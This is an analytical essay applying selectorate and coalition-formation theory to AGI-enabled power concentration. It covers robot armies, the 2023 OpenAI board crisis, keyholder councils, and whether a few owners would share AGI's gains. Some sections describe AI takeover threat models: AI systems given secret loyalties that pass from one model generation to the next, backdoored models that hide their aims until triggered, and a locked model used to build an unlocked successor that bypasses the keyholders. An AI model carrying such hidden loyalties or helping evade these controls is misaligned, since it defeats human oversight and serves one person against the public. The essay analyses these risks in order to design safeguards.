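A ruler who no longer needs her citizens' taxes still needs people to fight for her, run her ministries and maintain her equipment. Selectorate theory assumes that nobody rules alone, which has been true of every government so far. But AGI could do the work of many of these people, and if a ruler needed nobody's help, she would have no coalition to reward.

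Whether replacing workers with machines reduces W depends on whose orders the machines follow. Suppose five generals command 100,000 soldiers, and a president would fall if she lost the generals. If robots replace the soldiers but take their orders from the generals, W is still five, and each general may be stronger because his troops can no longer refuse to follow him. If the robots take their orders directly from the president, she no longer needs the generals either, and W falls.

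### Soldiers, officials, engineers and financiers

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy. The AI systems they describe would surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could also control robots. A leader could make a workforce of these systems "singularly loyal", meaning that it follows her orders above anyone else's.

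Soldiers are the clearest case of supporters a ruler might no longer need. Mature democracies rarely suffer military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. Anyone planning a coup has to persuade many people, some of whom may refuse or report the plan. Robot soldiers would remove that obstacle if their command structure put the coup leader's orders above the law. Forethought describes how such a command structure could arise without anyone planning it. In its scenario, an army hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots during a confrontation with a rival power and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. A coup leader would not need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the fight.

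*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) reviews models in which a dictator who relies on the army to suppress protest gives it the means to demand concessions or overthrow him. He could avoid giving soldiers this leverage by using machines under his direct control instead. The same applies to the police, although software can take over surveillance long before robots can make arrests. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 once factories produce them in large numbers. But robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every physical task.

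Officials can obstruct a leader by refusing an order, working slowly or talking to a newspaper. An able minister is useful to a dictator but also better equipped to betray him. Dictators often appoint loyalists to posts that require competence, which Egorov and Sonin (2026) explain in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* as a way of staying in office. AI could end this trade-off by supplying both competence and obedience. Leaders may also automate ministries simply to save money or, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, to keep up with rivals, so a civil service could lose its capacity to refuse orders before anyone tried to misuse it.

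Some officials matter more for their authority than for their labour. A judge can free a prisoner because the jailers obey the court. Software that wrote better judgments would not take this power away. The judge would lose it only if the jailers, human or machine, stopped obeying.

Engineers have power in AI companies because they build the systems and can see how their employers use them. Once AI can do AI research, an executive could replace the engineers, restrict access to the most capable models, and have the existing systems build the next ones. Forethought is particularly concerned about secret loyalties, hidden tendencies in AI systems to serve one person while appearing to serve an institution. An executive could order one generation of AI to build a secret loyalty into the next. If armies later bought descendants of these systems, the executive could control weapons without ever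 having held a military post. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims until a trigger appears, but as of 2025 the deception was basic and easy to find.

Financiers supply capital, so AI can't replace them by doing their jobs. They have the most influence while a project is still raising money for chips and data centres, which Forethought expects could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A project whose AI earned enough to pay for its own expansion would no longer need them. It would still need electricity and new chips, and the companies or countries that control these might remain essential supporters for years after the financiers had lost their influence.

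A leader could eventually drop even the allies who helped her take power. Supporters who foresee this should demand more for their help. In the earlier example, a leader who needed five supporters from a pool of a thousand could keep them with 1.1% of her budget, because they expected to receive private goods for as long as they stayed loyal. Suppose instead that each supporter has a 20% chance per round of being replaced by a machine and losing those rewards, whether she or a successor is in power. Under the same survival condition, she would then have to spend 8.5% of her budget. The calculation is rough because it holds W at five throughout, but the higher cost gives a leader a clear reason to hide any plan to automate her supporters' jobs until she has done it.

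### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI's dispute over its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 shows how much the people with formal power to remove a leader can differ from the people whose support he needs. A nonprofit board of six, including Altman and its chairman, Greg Brockman, controlled the company. On 17 November, the other four members fired Altman, removed him from the board, and removed Brockman as chairman. The board said that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. It had clear legal authority to make these changes. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no board seat or vote.

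Brockman resigned the same day. On 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire him and Altman to lead a new AI research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured the staff that it had jobs for all of them. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, and Mira Murati, whom the board had first chosen to replace him.

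By 22 November OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed, joined by Bret Taylor and Larry Summers on a new initial board. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer seat.

Under OpenAI's charter, Altman needed the support of enough directors to prevent a majority against him. He lost that majority but returned because the staff could leave together and Microsoft could employ them, though neither had a vote. The board could still appoint a chief executive, but that person might have had almost nobody to manage. Employees also had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, but many may simply have thought that the board had acted badly and explained itself poorly.

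The same dispute would go differently if AI did the employees' work, because their resignations would no longer stop research or shut down the service. Staff might still take valuable knowledge to a competitor or warn the public, but only about what they had been able to see. Microsoft's leverage would last longer, because OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's data centres.

Automation could strengthen either the board or the chief executive, because it would remove the leverage that employees used in 2023 to restore a chief executive whom the board had dismissed. If the company's AI systems took instructions from the board's appointee, four votes would be enough to remove him, and a staff revolt could not reverse the decision. If the systems followed his personal instructions, he would keep control even after the directors voted him out.

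### How likely is control by a few people?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), an article from Forethought's newsletter, a researcher who posts as nonplus estimates a 23% chance, roughly, that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is a 50% chance that both conditions are met, the chance that they are met and such a small group takes control is about 12%.

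More than half of this risk involves heads of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and a democracy's elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8% of the risk, mainly because their own government could notice their growing power and stop them. In selectorate terms, a company leader may have replaced his engineers with AI but still has no army or police force. A president can supply those in exchange for the company's AI.

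nonplus warns that the ranges around these figures are wide. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, so the model is not independent evidence for the total. The figures are more useful for comparing routes, since the argument that governments can restrain companies does not depend on whether the total is 10% or 40%. The definition also covers some arrangements meant as safeguards. Nine keyholders who jointly controlled AGI and answered to nobody would be fewer than 25 people controlling the future.

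### Whether a coalition keeps its size

An alliance between a president and a company leader, or a council of keyholders, might not last. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analyse this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, each member of a ruling group has a certain amount of power, such as weapons, money or followers. Any subgroup with more than half of the group's power can expel the others, who lose everything and cannot return. When the expulsions stop, the survivors divide a fixed prize in proportion to their power. Gehlbach and colleagues stress that, in this model, the survivors of one purge cannot credibly promise not to start another.

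Suppose first that the members are nearly equal in power, but no two groups are exactly equal. In a group of two, the stronger member has more than half the power, so he expels the other and takes the whole prize. In a group of three, any two can expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. The weaker one therefore refuses to take part, and all three stay.

In a group of four, three members can safely expel the fourth, because a group of three is stable. Three can also expel two from a group of five. In a group of six, three members can outweigh the other three if they include enough of the stronger ones. Groups of four, five and six therefore all end up with three members.

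A group of seven is different, because three members are too weak to expel the other four. Four, five or six members could expel the rest, but the group that remained would soon shrink to three. The members who would lose their places in that second purge refuse to join the first, so all seven stay.

The same reasoning gives the general rule. If k is a stable size, k members can expel the rest from any larger group of up to 2k, so the next stable size is 2k + 1. This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. The last column of the table shows the results when expulsion takes more than two-thirds of the current members' power.

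| Members at the start | Members left under majority expulsion | Members left under two-thirds expulsion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 7 | 7 |

Raising the threshold for expelling a member makes some councils safer but others less safe. For example, three keyholders are safe when expulsion takes a majority, but under a two-thirds rule the two strongest can safely expel the third because neither can then expel the other.

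In a council of five, the three weakest members gain the most by acting together. If the members have powers of 100, 101, 102, 103 and 104, the three weakest hold 303 of the total of 510, enough to expel the other two. If members divide a prize of 1,000 in proportion to their power, the expulsion raises the weakest member's share from 196 to 330. She would get less in a trio with a stronger colleague, because her power would be a smaller fraction of the trio's total.

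These results require members to be fairly equal. A council of seven is stable if its strongest member is less than a third more powerful than its weakest, because no three members can then outweigh the other four. For a council of fifteen, the same reasoning guarantees stability only if the strongest is less than a seventh more powerful than the weakest. The founders of an AGI project might find it hard to keep fifteen governments or companies that close in power.

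When members are less equal, the most powerful can be in the greatest danger. Gehlbach and colleagues give the example of four people with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The strongest can defeat any two of the others combined, so nobody wants to be left in a group of three with him. The three weaker members have a combined power of 12, enough to expel him, and they do so because they form a stable trio without him. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin compare this with what happened to Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet security chief, whose colleagues arrested him a few months after Stalin's death in 1953. If a fifth person with a power of 20 represents Stalin, the group of five is stable. Stalin's death put Beria in danger even though Beria had not become any stronger.

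A vacancy could have the same effect on a council of keyholders. If one of seven nearly equal members died or resigned, the remaining six would have an incentive to shrink to three. A charter would therefore need a procedure for filling empty seats quickly that the remaining members could not delay.

Forethought proposes a project founded by nine countries. If the founders were equal, their number would fall to seven under either rule in the table, but the United States would hold 52% of the votes. If power followed votes, it could expel all the others. The proposal guards against this by requiring six founders to approve decryption. If that requirement stayed at six as members left, six founders could exclude the other three, but five of those six could not then exclude the sixth. If the requirement were instead two-thirds of current members, the number needed would fall as the council shrank.

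The model is more useful as a warning about incentives than as a forecast for any particular council. In the model, the prize is fixed, but an AGI project might be worth less after expelling the country that makes its chips. Expelled members are also powerless in the model, whereas a government that lost its key would still have an army and could retaliate. Keyholders might also value one another's advice or feel bound by a treaty. The model applies best when members mainly want a larger share and nobody outside the group can enforce the group's rules.

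It also takes each member's power as given. If one of seven equal keyholders gained control of AI systems that made her stronger than the other six together, the stable size would be one. To stop her, her colleagues would have to act before she reached that point, so she would have a reason to hide how quickly her power was growing.

### The threat of revolt

Milan Svolik's 2009 model of power-sharing in dictatorships deals with this kind of concealment. The dictator's allies cannot fully observe what he does, and he cannot credibly promise to leave their share of power alone. They can threaten a coup if he takes too much, but coups are dangerous and the signs of a power grab are often ambiguous, so they may tolerate a series of small ones. According to Gehlbach and colleagues, he can gradually usurp power at his supporters' expense and may become a personal autocrat. The threat of a coup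 then no longer restrains him.

Insiders have often relied on armed people to threaten rulers. Gehlbach and colleagues, citing Svolik's 2012 book, report that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, almost half involved the military, and about a third involved overt violence. A ruler who replaced her soldiers with machines that obeyed only her would remove one of the main ways insiders have disciplined rulers.

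Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, shows why a ruler's promises are worth little without such a threat. A possible rival first decides whether to build his own organisation or work within the regime. The ruler then decides whether to give him a share of the spoils, and the rival decides whether to rebel. A rival who has built no organisation cannot win a revolt, so the ruler gives him nothing and he has to accept it. Magaloni presents this as a weakness in selectorate theory, which assumes that private rewards can keep a coalition loyal.

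A rival with his own organisation has the opposite problem. Let O be the value of holding office, v his chance of winning a revolt, f the fraction of the benefits of office that his organisation already controls, and r the cost of rebelling. He rebels if

vO − r > fO.

The ruler's payment to him does not appear in this condition because he has already received it and keeps it whether or not he rebels. Suppose that office is worth 100, he controls 10% of its benefits, and he loses 20 by rebelling, whether or not he succeeds. With a 50% chance of success, rebelling is worth 30 to him and not rebelling is worth 10, so he rebels. If the ruler's automated guards cut his chance to 25%, rebelling is worth only 5, so he does not rebel. If the guards also took away his organisation, he would again be one of the loyal friends who get nothing.

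Magaloni's solution is for the ruler to give a political party control over appointments. Supporters then work within the regime because they expect the party to promote them over many years, whatever the ruler prefers. This works only if the party really controls the posts and seems likely to survive. A council of AGI keyholders might play a similar role if it controlled who runs the project and who receives its benefits, and if the commander could not take those powers back. Courts and legislatures whose members depend on her for their posts would give the keyholders little protection.

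### Keys that the commander cannot bypass

A keyholder belongs to the winning coalition only while the commander needs that person's consent to get what she wants. Suppose an AI system checks for six approvals before it starts a restricted task. If the commander can retrain the system, replace it or order it to skip the check, she doesn't need the keyholders, and W is one regardless of the charter's rules. Multi-key control can keep W above one only if whoever commands the AI that enforces the rules cannot use it to bypass the keyholders.

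Keyholders must therefore control changes to the AI as well as its use. Otherwise the commander could have the locked model design an unlocked successor. Forethought recommends that AI research systems refuse to help anyone evade security or insert secret loyalties, and that security measures apply to senior executives too. It also recommends audits for secret loyalties, but a commander with much better AI than the auditors have might be able to hide one from them.

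Keyholders therefore need capabilities of their own. Forethought proposes that several independent groups have access to the most capable AI, that armies buy their systems from more than one supplier, and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. In a December 2025 interview, Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi that she was excited about giving several branches of government access to the best systems. Keyholders with their own AI advisers would be more likely to notice a power grab in time to stop it.

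AI systems that can refuse a commander also have drawbacks. They may refuse a lawful order in an emergency, and in a constitutional crisis the courts and the president may disagree about what the law is. As of 2025, armies designed their AI systems only to follow instructions and left human operators responsible for staying within the law. Commanders may be reluctant to let machines judge whether an order is lawful. Independent power also makes keyholders more dangerous to one another. In Magaloni's game, a rival with a good enough chance of winning rebels even after the ruler has paid him. Each keyholder would need enough power to help stop a commander but too little to take over alone.

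Suppose a commander orders her AI to cancel the keys of three governments. If their only protection is a list of members on a server the AI controls, they can't stop her. They have a better chance if staff who answer to them can cut the power to a data centre by hand, or if the project needs new chips from them every year. She could still try to replace those staff with robots or build her own chip factories, so the governments would also need to be able to veto either plan before it was completed.

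## Whether a few keyholders would share the benefits anyway

A small group that needed nobody else's work or consent could still choose to use AGI for everyone's benefit. People who expect this usually give one or more of four reasons: AGI will make public goods cheap, even greedy owners will eventually have everything they want, whoever owns an economy gains from its growth, and most people care at least a little about others. None of these reasons requires a large winning coalition, so if they are sound, a group of five keyholders might do nearly as much good as a group of five million.

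### Which benefits keyholders could withhold

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether a supplier can shut people out. *Public Goods and the Theory of Government* uses the first test, defining collective goods as those that everyone can consume without reducing anyone else's consumption. In Zeilberger's version of selectorate theory, a public good is one that nobody uses up and nobody can be denied, while anything that benefits only the winning coalition counts as private. A drug reserved for the coalition is a private good in his model, even if curing everyone else would cost almost nothing.

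Applied to AGI, the two tests give roughly the following results.

| Use of AGI | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can keyholders shut people out? |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing pandemics, wars or uncontrolled AI | No | Rarely |
| New scientific knowledge | No | Only by keeping it secret or enforcing patents |
| Medicines and treatments for ageing | The formula does not; doses and clinics do | Yes |
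| Advice and services from the AGI | Somewhat, because each request takes computing power | Yes, by account or by country |
| Income, land and computing power | Yes | Yes |
| Status | Yes, because one person's rise is another's fall | Yes |

Safety from catastrophe is the benefit most likely to reach outsiders, since keyholders can hardly stop a pandemic from reaching their own families without protecting other people too. But they might build shelters or stockpile a vaccine for themselves. They might also spend too little on protection that everyone shares. If a safety measure costs 100 and is worth 1 to each person on Earth, five selfish keyholders together gain only 5 from it, so they will not pay for it.

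Keyholders largely decide whether knowledge, medicines and AI services are public goods, as with the vaccine formula in the earlier example. Companies usually restrict a product so that they can charge for it, but that motive weakens if AGI has left most people with nothing to pay with. Keyholders could also restrict a good to keep their supporters loyal, which does not depend on having customers. For example, a commander has a strong hold over supporters who need a yearly dose of a treatment that only she can supply.

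### If public goods become cheap

In the earlier worked examples, a leader with five supporters (W = 5) spent a share W/(W + p) of her coalition spending on public goods, where p is the price of one unit. At a price of 100, that share was 4.8%. If AGI cut the price to 5, the share would rise to 50%. With 1,000 to spend, the coalition would buy 100 units of public goods instead of about 0.5, and an outsider's benefit would rise from 0.7 to 10, half that of a coalition member. Raising the number of keyholders from five to nine would have a much smaller effect.

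The calculation holds the price of private goods at 1, but AGI could also make yachts, houses and servants cheaper. If a unit of private goods for one person costs c, the same reasoning gives

public share of spending = cW/(cW + p).

Only the ratio of the two prices affects the share. The table shows what a coalition of five would buy with 1,000.

| Price of public goods (p) | Price of private goods per person (c) | Public share | Public goods (x) | Private goods per member (z) |
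|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.8% | 0.5 | 190 |
| 5 | 1 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 4.8% | 9.5 | 3,810 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 2.0 | 19,802 |

When both prices fall by the same proportion, the public share does not change, but outsiders get twenty times as many public goods as before. They gain something even in the last row, where the price of private goods falls much faster. Cheaper public goods therefore make outsiders better off in absolute terms, whether or not they narrow the gap with the keyholders.

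Nobody knows which price would fall faster. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), an economic model of how AI affects public budgets, assumes in most of its cases, without measuring it, that automation advances at least as much in private production as in public services that a government provides directly. Scientific discoveries might become cheap sooner than most consumer goods, since AGI could do research without robots, and land in central London would not become cheap at all.

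The result also depends on how quickly people tire of each kind of good. Under the logarithmic benefit function used earlier, cutting p from 100 to 5 while c stays at 1 raises the share of spending that goes to public goods only from 45% to 50%, though the quantity of public goods grows from 4.5 units to 100.

A more serious objection is that the 50% is a share of what the leader spends on her coalition, and she only has to spend enough to keep it loyal. In the earlier example of five keyholders out of nine, she spent 4.3% of her budget. Cutting p to 5 raises this to 11.1%. Half of that, 5.6% of the budget, goes to public goods, and she keeps the 89% she doesn't spend.

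The leader has to spend more to keep her supporters because deserters keep the public goods, which weakens the loyalty norm. This gives her a reason to turn public goods into club goods, which only her coalition can use. If she could do this with all of them at the same price, deserters would risk losing everything, and she could keep her supporters for 4% of the budget instead of 11.1%.

Her supporters should object to this even if they don't care about outsiders. In the same example, each of them gets a benefit of 6.7 per round when the goods are open to everyone, but only 4.0 when she can take them away. Keyholders who expect a commander to keep them loyal by threatening to withhold medicine would therefore have a selfish reason to make the project's charter require it to publish its medical discoveries. Members of a council without a commander don't have this reason, because nobody is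 buying their loyalty.

### If the owners run out of things to want

AGI might make its owners so rich that generosity would cost them almost nothing. If the world economy grew a thousandfold, a gift of 0.1% of its output would equal everything the world produces today. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that a tiny amount of redistribution, plus private charity, might let even the poor live in luxury.

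Suppose that each of five keyholders wants at most 100 units of private goods at a price of 1 per unit. Those goods would cost 500 in total, which is half of a budget of 1,000 but only 0.5% of a budget of 100,000. With the larger budget, the keyholders wouldn't need the remaining money for themselves and could spend it on anything else they value even slightly, but they would have no need to give it away.

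Rulers have seldom stopped wanting more. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, points out that an autocrat's consumption is not limited by how much food, shelter or clothing one person can use. Versailles and Imelda Marcos's three thousand pairs of shoes were expensive, but he thinks autocrats' desire for military power, prestige and territory has cost their societies far more. Satisfying the Soviet Union's dictators took a large share of the country's output.

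Some of these wants have no natural limit because they are relative to what others have. If two rival keyholders each want the stronger army, no fixed number of drones will satisfy them both. Economic growth then pays for larger armies on both sides without making either more secure. The desire to be the richest person in the world has no natural limit for the same reason.

Other wants are absolute but could absorb almost any amount of resources. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality*, a reply to a scenario in which people own galaxies, accepts that nobody gains much from a larger mansion but argues that years of life are different. In the very distant future, a person's possible lifespan might be almost proportional to the usable energy she controlled, so someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. Forethought's *Moral public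 goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example in which people soon tire of food, shelter and luxuries but never of creating simulations of themselves. In that example, a single person in charge of $100 trillion spends $400 on comforts and the rest on simulations.

Both examples are speculative, but they show that one unlimited want is enough to defeat the argument. Even if a keyholder has satisfied all her other desires, she will still spend her remaining money on that one.

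*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* adds that trying to seize everything risks a fight. People who have most of what they want should prefer a safe share of vast resources to a gamble on getting them all. How strongly they prefer it depends on how quickly additional resources lose value to them. Suppose a keyholder can take 100,000 units peacefully or try to seize 1,000,000, getting nothing if she fails. If each unit is worth as much to her as the last, she will try whenever her chance of success is above 10%. If her benefit grows with the square root of what she holds, she needs a chance above 32%, and if it grows with the logarithm, above 83%.

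This argument gives keyholders a reason to share only with people who could fight back. A keyholder has reason to compromise with eight others who hold keys, armies or chip factories. But if she and her colleagues have a 99% chance of taking the rest of the world's share, even logarithmic utility would not give them enough reason to refrain.

The wealth also has to reach the public. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* (2025) models an economy in which machines do some tasks and people do others. Whether the gains can pay for broad transfers depends on how capable the AI is, how much of the economy it can automate, and how much of the income from automated capital public institutions can capture. Abundance implies that the first two are high enough. But if the owners decide how much public institutions can capture, transfers could be very small even if output is enormous.

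### If the owners gain from growth

A thief can have a reason to provide public goods. Olson got this idea while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a warlord in 1920s China who taxed his territory heavily and used his army to suppress other bandits. Most people there apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he drove out. A roving bandit takes everything because the next one would take whatever he left. A stationary bandit, like the one in McGuire and Olson's model, expects to collect taxes year after year, so he protects his subjects from other thieves and pays for public goods.

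How much he provides depends on his share of the economy. If he receives a fraction s of any increase in national income, he keeps spending until the last dollar brings him back exactly one dollar:

s × (increase in national income) = 1, so increase in national income = 1/s.

A ruler who takes a third of all income stops spending on public goods when the last dollar spent adds three dollars to the economy. He turns down a road that costs 100 and adds 200, because his share would be only 67. A group with a larger stake would spend more. According to Olson, a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it has reason to keep seeking favours until they cost society at least a hundred times what the lobby gains.

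The same reasoning explains why a majority takes less than an autocrat does. Suppose tax revenue peaks at a rate of one third. At that rate, the last dollar the autocrat collects shrinks the economy by three dollars, which costs him one dollar in other tax, so he breaks even. A majority that also earns a third of national income in the market would also lose a dollar of those earnings, so it would choose a lower rate. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, shows that a governing group that owns enough of the economy stops transferring income to itself and taxes only to pay for public goods.

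On this account, a few people who owned an entire AGI economy might look like ideal rulers. Their share of output would be 1, so they would pay for every public good that added more to output than it cost. They might also plan further ahead than most autocrats. Olson explains that a ruler who does not expect to last will seize any asset worth more than the tax it would yield during his remaining time in office. If a factory is worth 100 and pays 5 a year in tax, a ruler who expects ten more years in office gains by confiscating it, while one who expects thirty does not. Keyholders with secure positions and treatments for ageing could expect to stay in power for much longer than that.

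The keyholders would maximize the economy's output, but people might no longer contribute to it. In McGuire's model, output comes from citizens' labour combined with public investment, and citizens decide how much to work after seeing what the government does. McGuire finds that a selfish autocrat may even invest more than a benevolent government would, to make up for the damage his taxes do. If machines replaced the citizens, the autocrat would invest in whatever helps machines.

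Suppose a health programme costs 100 and raises the value of people's work by 150. A bandit with a one-third share would reject it, since he would get back only 50, while owners of the whole economy would accept it. If AGI then cut the value of people's work to a tenth, the programme would add only 15, and even those owners would reject it. Owning the whole economy gives the owners more reason to care about people's productivity, but that doesn't help people whose work has no value.

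The owners would still profit from providing some public goods. A machine economy needs peace, reliable electricity, scientific research and protection from large disasters, and the owners could not easily confine all of these benefits to machines. Schools and clinics would be harder to justify as profitable. Other human needs would conflict with the machine economy, because farms and towns occupy land that the owners could use for power stations and data centres.

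Olson writes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to conquer other tribes or keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own subsistence to justify guarding them. If human work lost its value, keyholders would similarly have no economic reason to force anyone to work. They would be more likely to neglect people than to exploit them, although a neglected population could still obstruct their plans. The argument from ownership is therefore a reason to expect protection while human work is valuable, but it becomes much weaker once it is not, which is when people would need protection most.

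### If keyholders care a little about others

Most people are somewhat altruistic. Many would like extreme poverty to end but would not pay for it alone, because one person's contribution changes so little. The researcher Paul Christiano calls such a cause a moral public good, meaning something that many people want for moral reasons but no one values enough to fund alone. Forethought applies the idea to futures in which either a few people or a great many decide how to spend the wealth that AI creates.

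Suppose that each of n people values a dollar spent on herself k times as much as a dollar spent on the shared cause. If k is above 1, none of them will give alone. If they all agree to give together, each dollar that one of them gives up brings n dollars to the cause, so each is better off when

n > k.

With five keyholders, the agreement works only if each values her own dollar less than five times as much as a dollar for the cause; with nine, the limit is nine times. Forethought tentatively considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and at those ratios neither council would give anything. *The benevolence of the butcher* describes a scenario in which 10,000 owners of automated industry trade with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Under the same condition, those owners might fund a generous income for everybody if the ratio were 5,000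 and they could bind one another to pay.

In Forethought's $100 trillion example, people value simulations of themselves 5 billion times as much as the shared good. A sole ruler gives nothing to the shared good, and neither do 10 billion people with equal shares who act separately. If those people can coordinate, each spends $100 on comforts and the remaining $99 trillion goes to the shared good.

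Such extreme results come from assuming that people never tire of either kind of spending. With diminishing returns, small groups give something. Suppose that a keyholder's benefit is the square root of what she spends on herself plus a tenth of the square root of what the whole group spends on the cause. Solving Forethought's equations for this case gives

share spent on the cause = n/(n + 100) if they coordinate, and 1/(1 + 100n) if they do not.

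| People sharing control (n) | Share for the cause if they coordinate | Share if each acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.0001% |

The middle column is again W/(W + p), with p = 100. A council whose members care about a cause a tenth as much as about themselves divides its budget as it would for a public good with a price of 100. The conclusion about small councils is therefore the same for mildly altruistic members as for self-interested ones.

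The last column shows that dividing control among people who cannot make agreements is worse than leaving it with one person. Each has less money, so she gives her own needs more weight, and each hopes that the others will pay. Small councils have an advantage because, as Olson explains, small groups can often cooperate voluntarily when every member gets a noticeable share of the benefit and can see whether the others are contributing. Five keyholders could negotiate an agreement among themselves, while ten million people would probably need a government to tax them. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts could replace that government.

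The result differs under other preferences. Many people seem to give away a fixed fraction of their income, however much good each dollar does. A council of such people would give the same fraction whether it had one member or nine. If each owner's wants are limited, concentrated ownership can leave more to give away. With 1,000 units in total and each owner keeping 1 before giving away the rest, a single owner gives 999, but 500 owners together give only 500. Forethought found that coordination never reduced giving under the preferences it examined, but spreading power more widely sometimes did.

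When keyholders agree to fund a cause together, they also choose the cause, and it may not be the one outsiders would choose. Someone who cares a hundred times as much about her own country as about the world gains more by cooperating with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people everywhere. Nine allied governments might agree most easily on goods for the alliance. People can also agree to fund harmful things, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively.

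A larger group is also more likely to include someone exceptionally good. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers people strongly motivated to pursue the right values, who might persuade or trade with other power-holders. If one person in a thousand is like this, a random group of five has a 0.5% chance of including at least one, and a group of nine has a 0.9% chance. But keyholders would not be a random sample, and the ambition that gets people into such positions could raise or lower the odds.

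One argument for generosity applies however few people hold power. Someone who thinks that many similar minds exist elsewhere in the universe might treat her own choice as evidence of theirs. If she funds something they all value, she can expect that they do too, and their combined funding would be enormous. Forethought notes that this reasoning, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, could lead even a world dictator to fund shared goods. But she would have to accept a disputed theory of rational choice and act on it with most of her fortune, which seems unlikely for someone selected for her skill in winning power.

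### Rich citizens without a say

Suppose five keyholders give everyone on Earth a large income, free medicine and safe streets, but keep every decision about AGI for themselves. In selectorate terms, the recipients are residents outside the selectorate, and they have no way to insist on these benefits.

Citizens could keep receiving payments for a long time, but this would depend on the keyholders' continued goodwill. If there were a 2% chance each year that the keyholders or their successors would end the payments for good, the payments would have a 36% chance of lasting fifty years. Even while the payments continued, citizens would have no say in matters such as what the AGI may tell people, whom its police may watch, and whether the keyholders' children inherit the keys.

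*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) describes a "philanthropic equilibrium" in which robot owners value one another's cooperation and cooperate only with owners who pay for everybody else's upkeep. This arrangement could sustain itself, but a shock or a new bargain among the owners could end it. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

They also see reason for optimism in the fact that nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose work has little market value, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, which shows that societies can support people who do not produce. This is encouraging for countries that remain democracies after AGI, but it is weaker evidence of what a closed council would do. Pensioners and their children vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners, so a politician who cut pensions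 would lose supporters she needs. Keyholders could cut the public's income without losing anyone in their winning coalition.

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals for sharing wealth by how much control over capital they give citizens. A universal basic income gives the least, since citizens can influence the machines that pay for it only by voting for people who tax and regulate the owners. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and can use them to govern companies. Universal basic capital gives the shares to individuals, who can vote them directly. Citizens would have the most control if each had a switch that could turn off a particular piece of equipment, much as a worker can go on strike. Trammell and Ho mention the risks of fitting critical infrastructure with such switches and offer the idea mainly to show how far control could go.

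People can lose shares more easily than votes. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* notes that Russians received shares of state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed but mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people had gained control. It proposes making each person's share of future resources impossible to sell, as many countries already do with pension rights. *On owning galaxies* raises the more basic question of whether property rights would survive the arrival of such powerful AI. A share is worth something only if whoever controls the courts and the police will honour it, so citizens without political power would keep even their private fortunes only as long as those in control allowed it.

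*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes giving each citizen a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that person could activate or lease to others. The aim is to replace the leverage workers have had from being able to withhold their labour. One person's portion would be too small to matter if withheld, so citizens would need something like a trade union to use their keys together. They would also need to stop the government or the companies from building enough computers outside the scheme to manage without theirs.

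## What changes when more people share control of AGI

People whose benefits depend on the keyholders' generosity would be more secure if the keyholders, or the leader the keyholders support, needed their support to stay in power. In selectorate theory, this requires a larger winning coalition, possibly a much larger one.

The table compares leaders who need 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 supporters, in each case just over half of the selectorate. It uses the two formulas from the earlier worked examples, one for how much of her budget R a leader spends on her coalition and one for how much of that spending goes to public goods. As before, R is 1,000, p is 100 and δ is 0.9.

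| Supporters needed (W) | Selectorate (S) | Spending on the coalition (share of R) | Spending on public goods (share of R) | Benefit to a member | Benefit to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 4.3% | 0.2% | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 99 | 6.3% | 2.1% | 1.4 | 0.5 |
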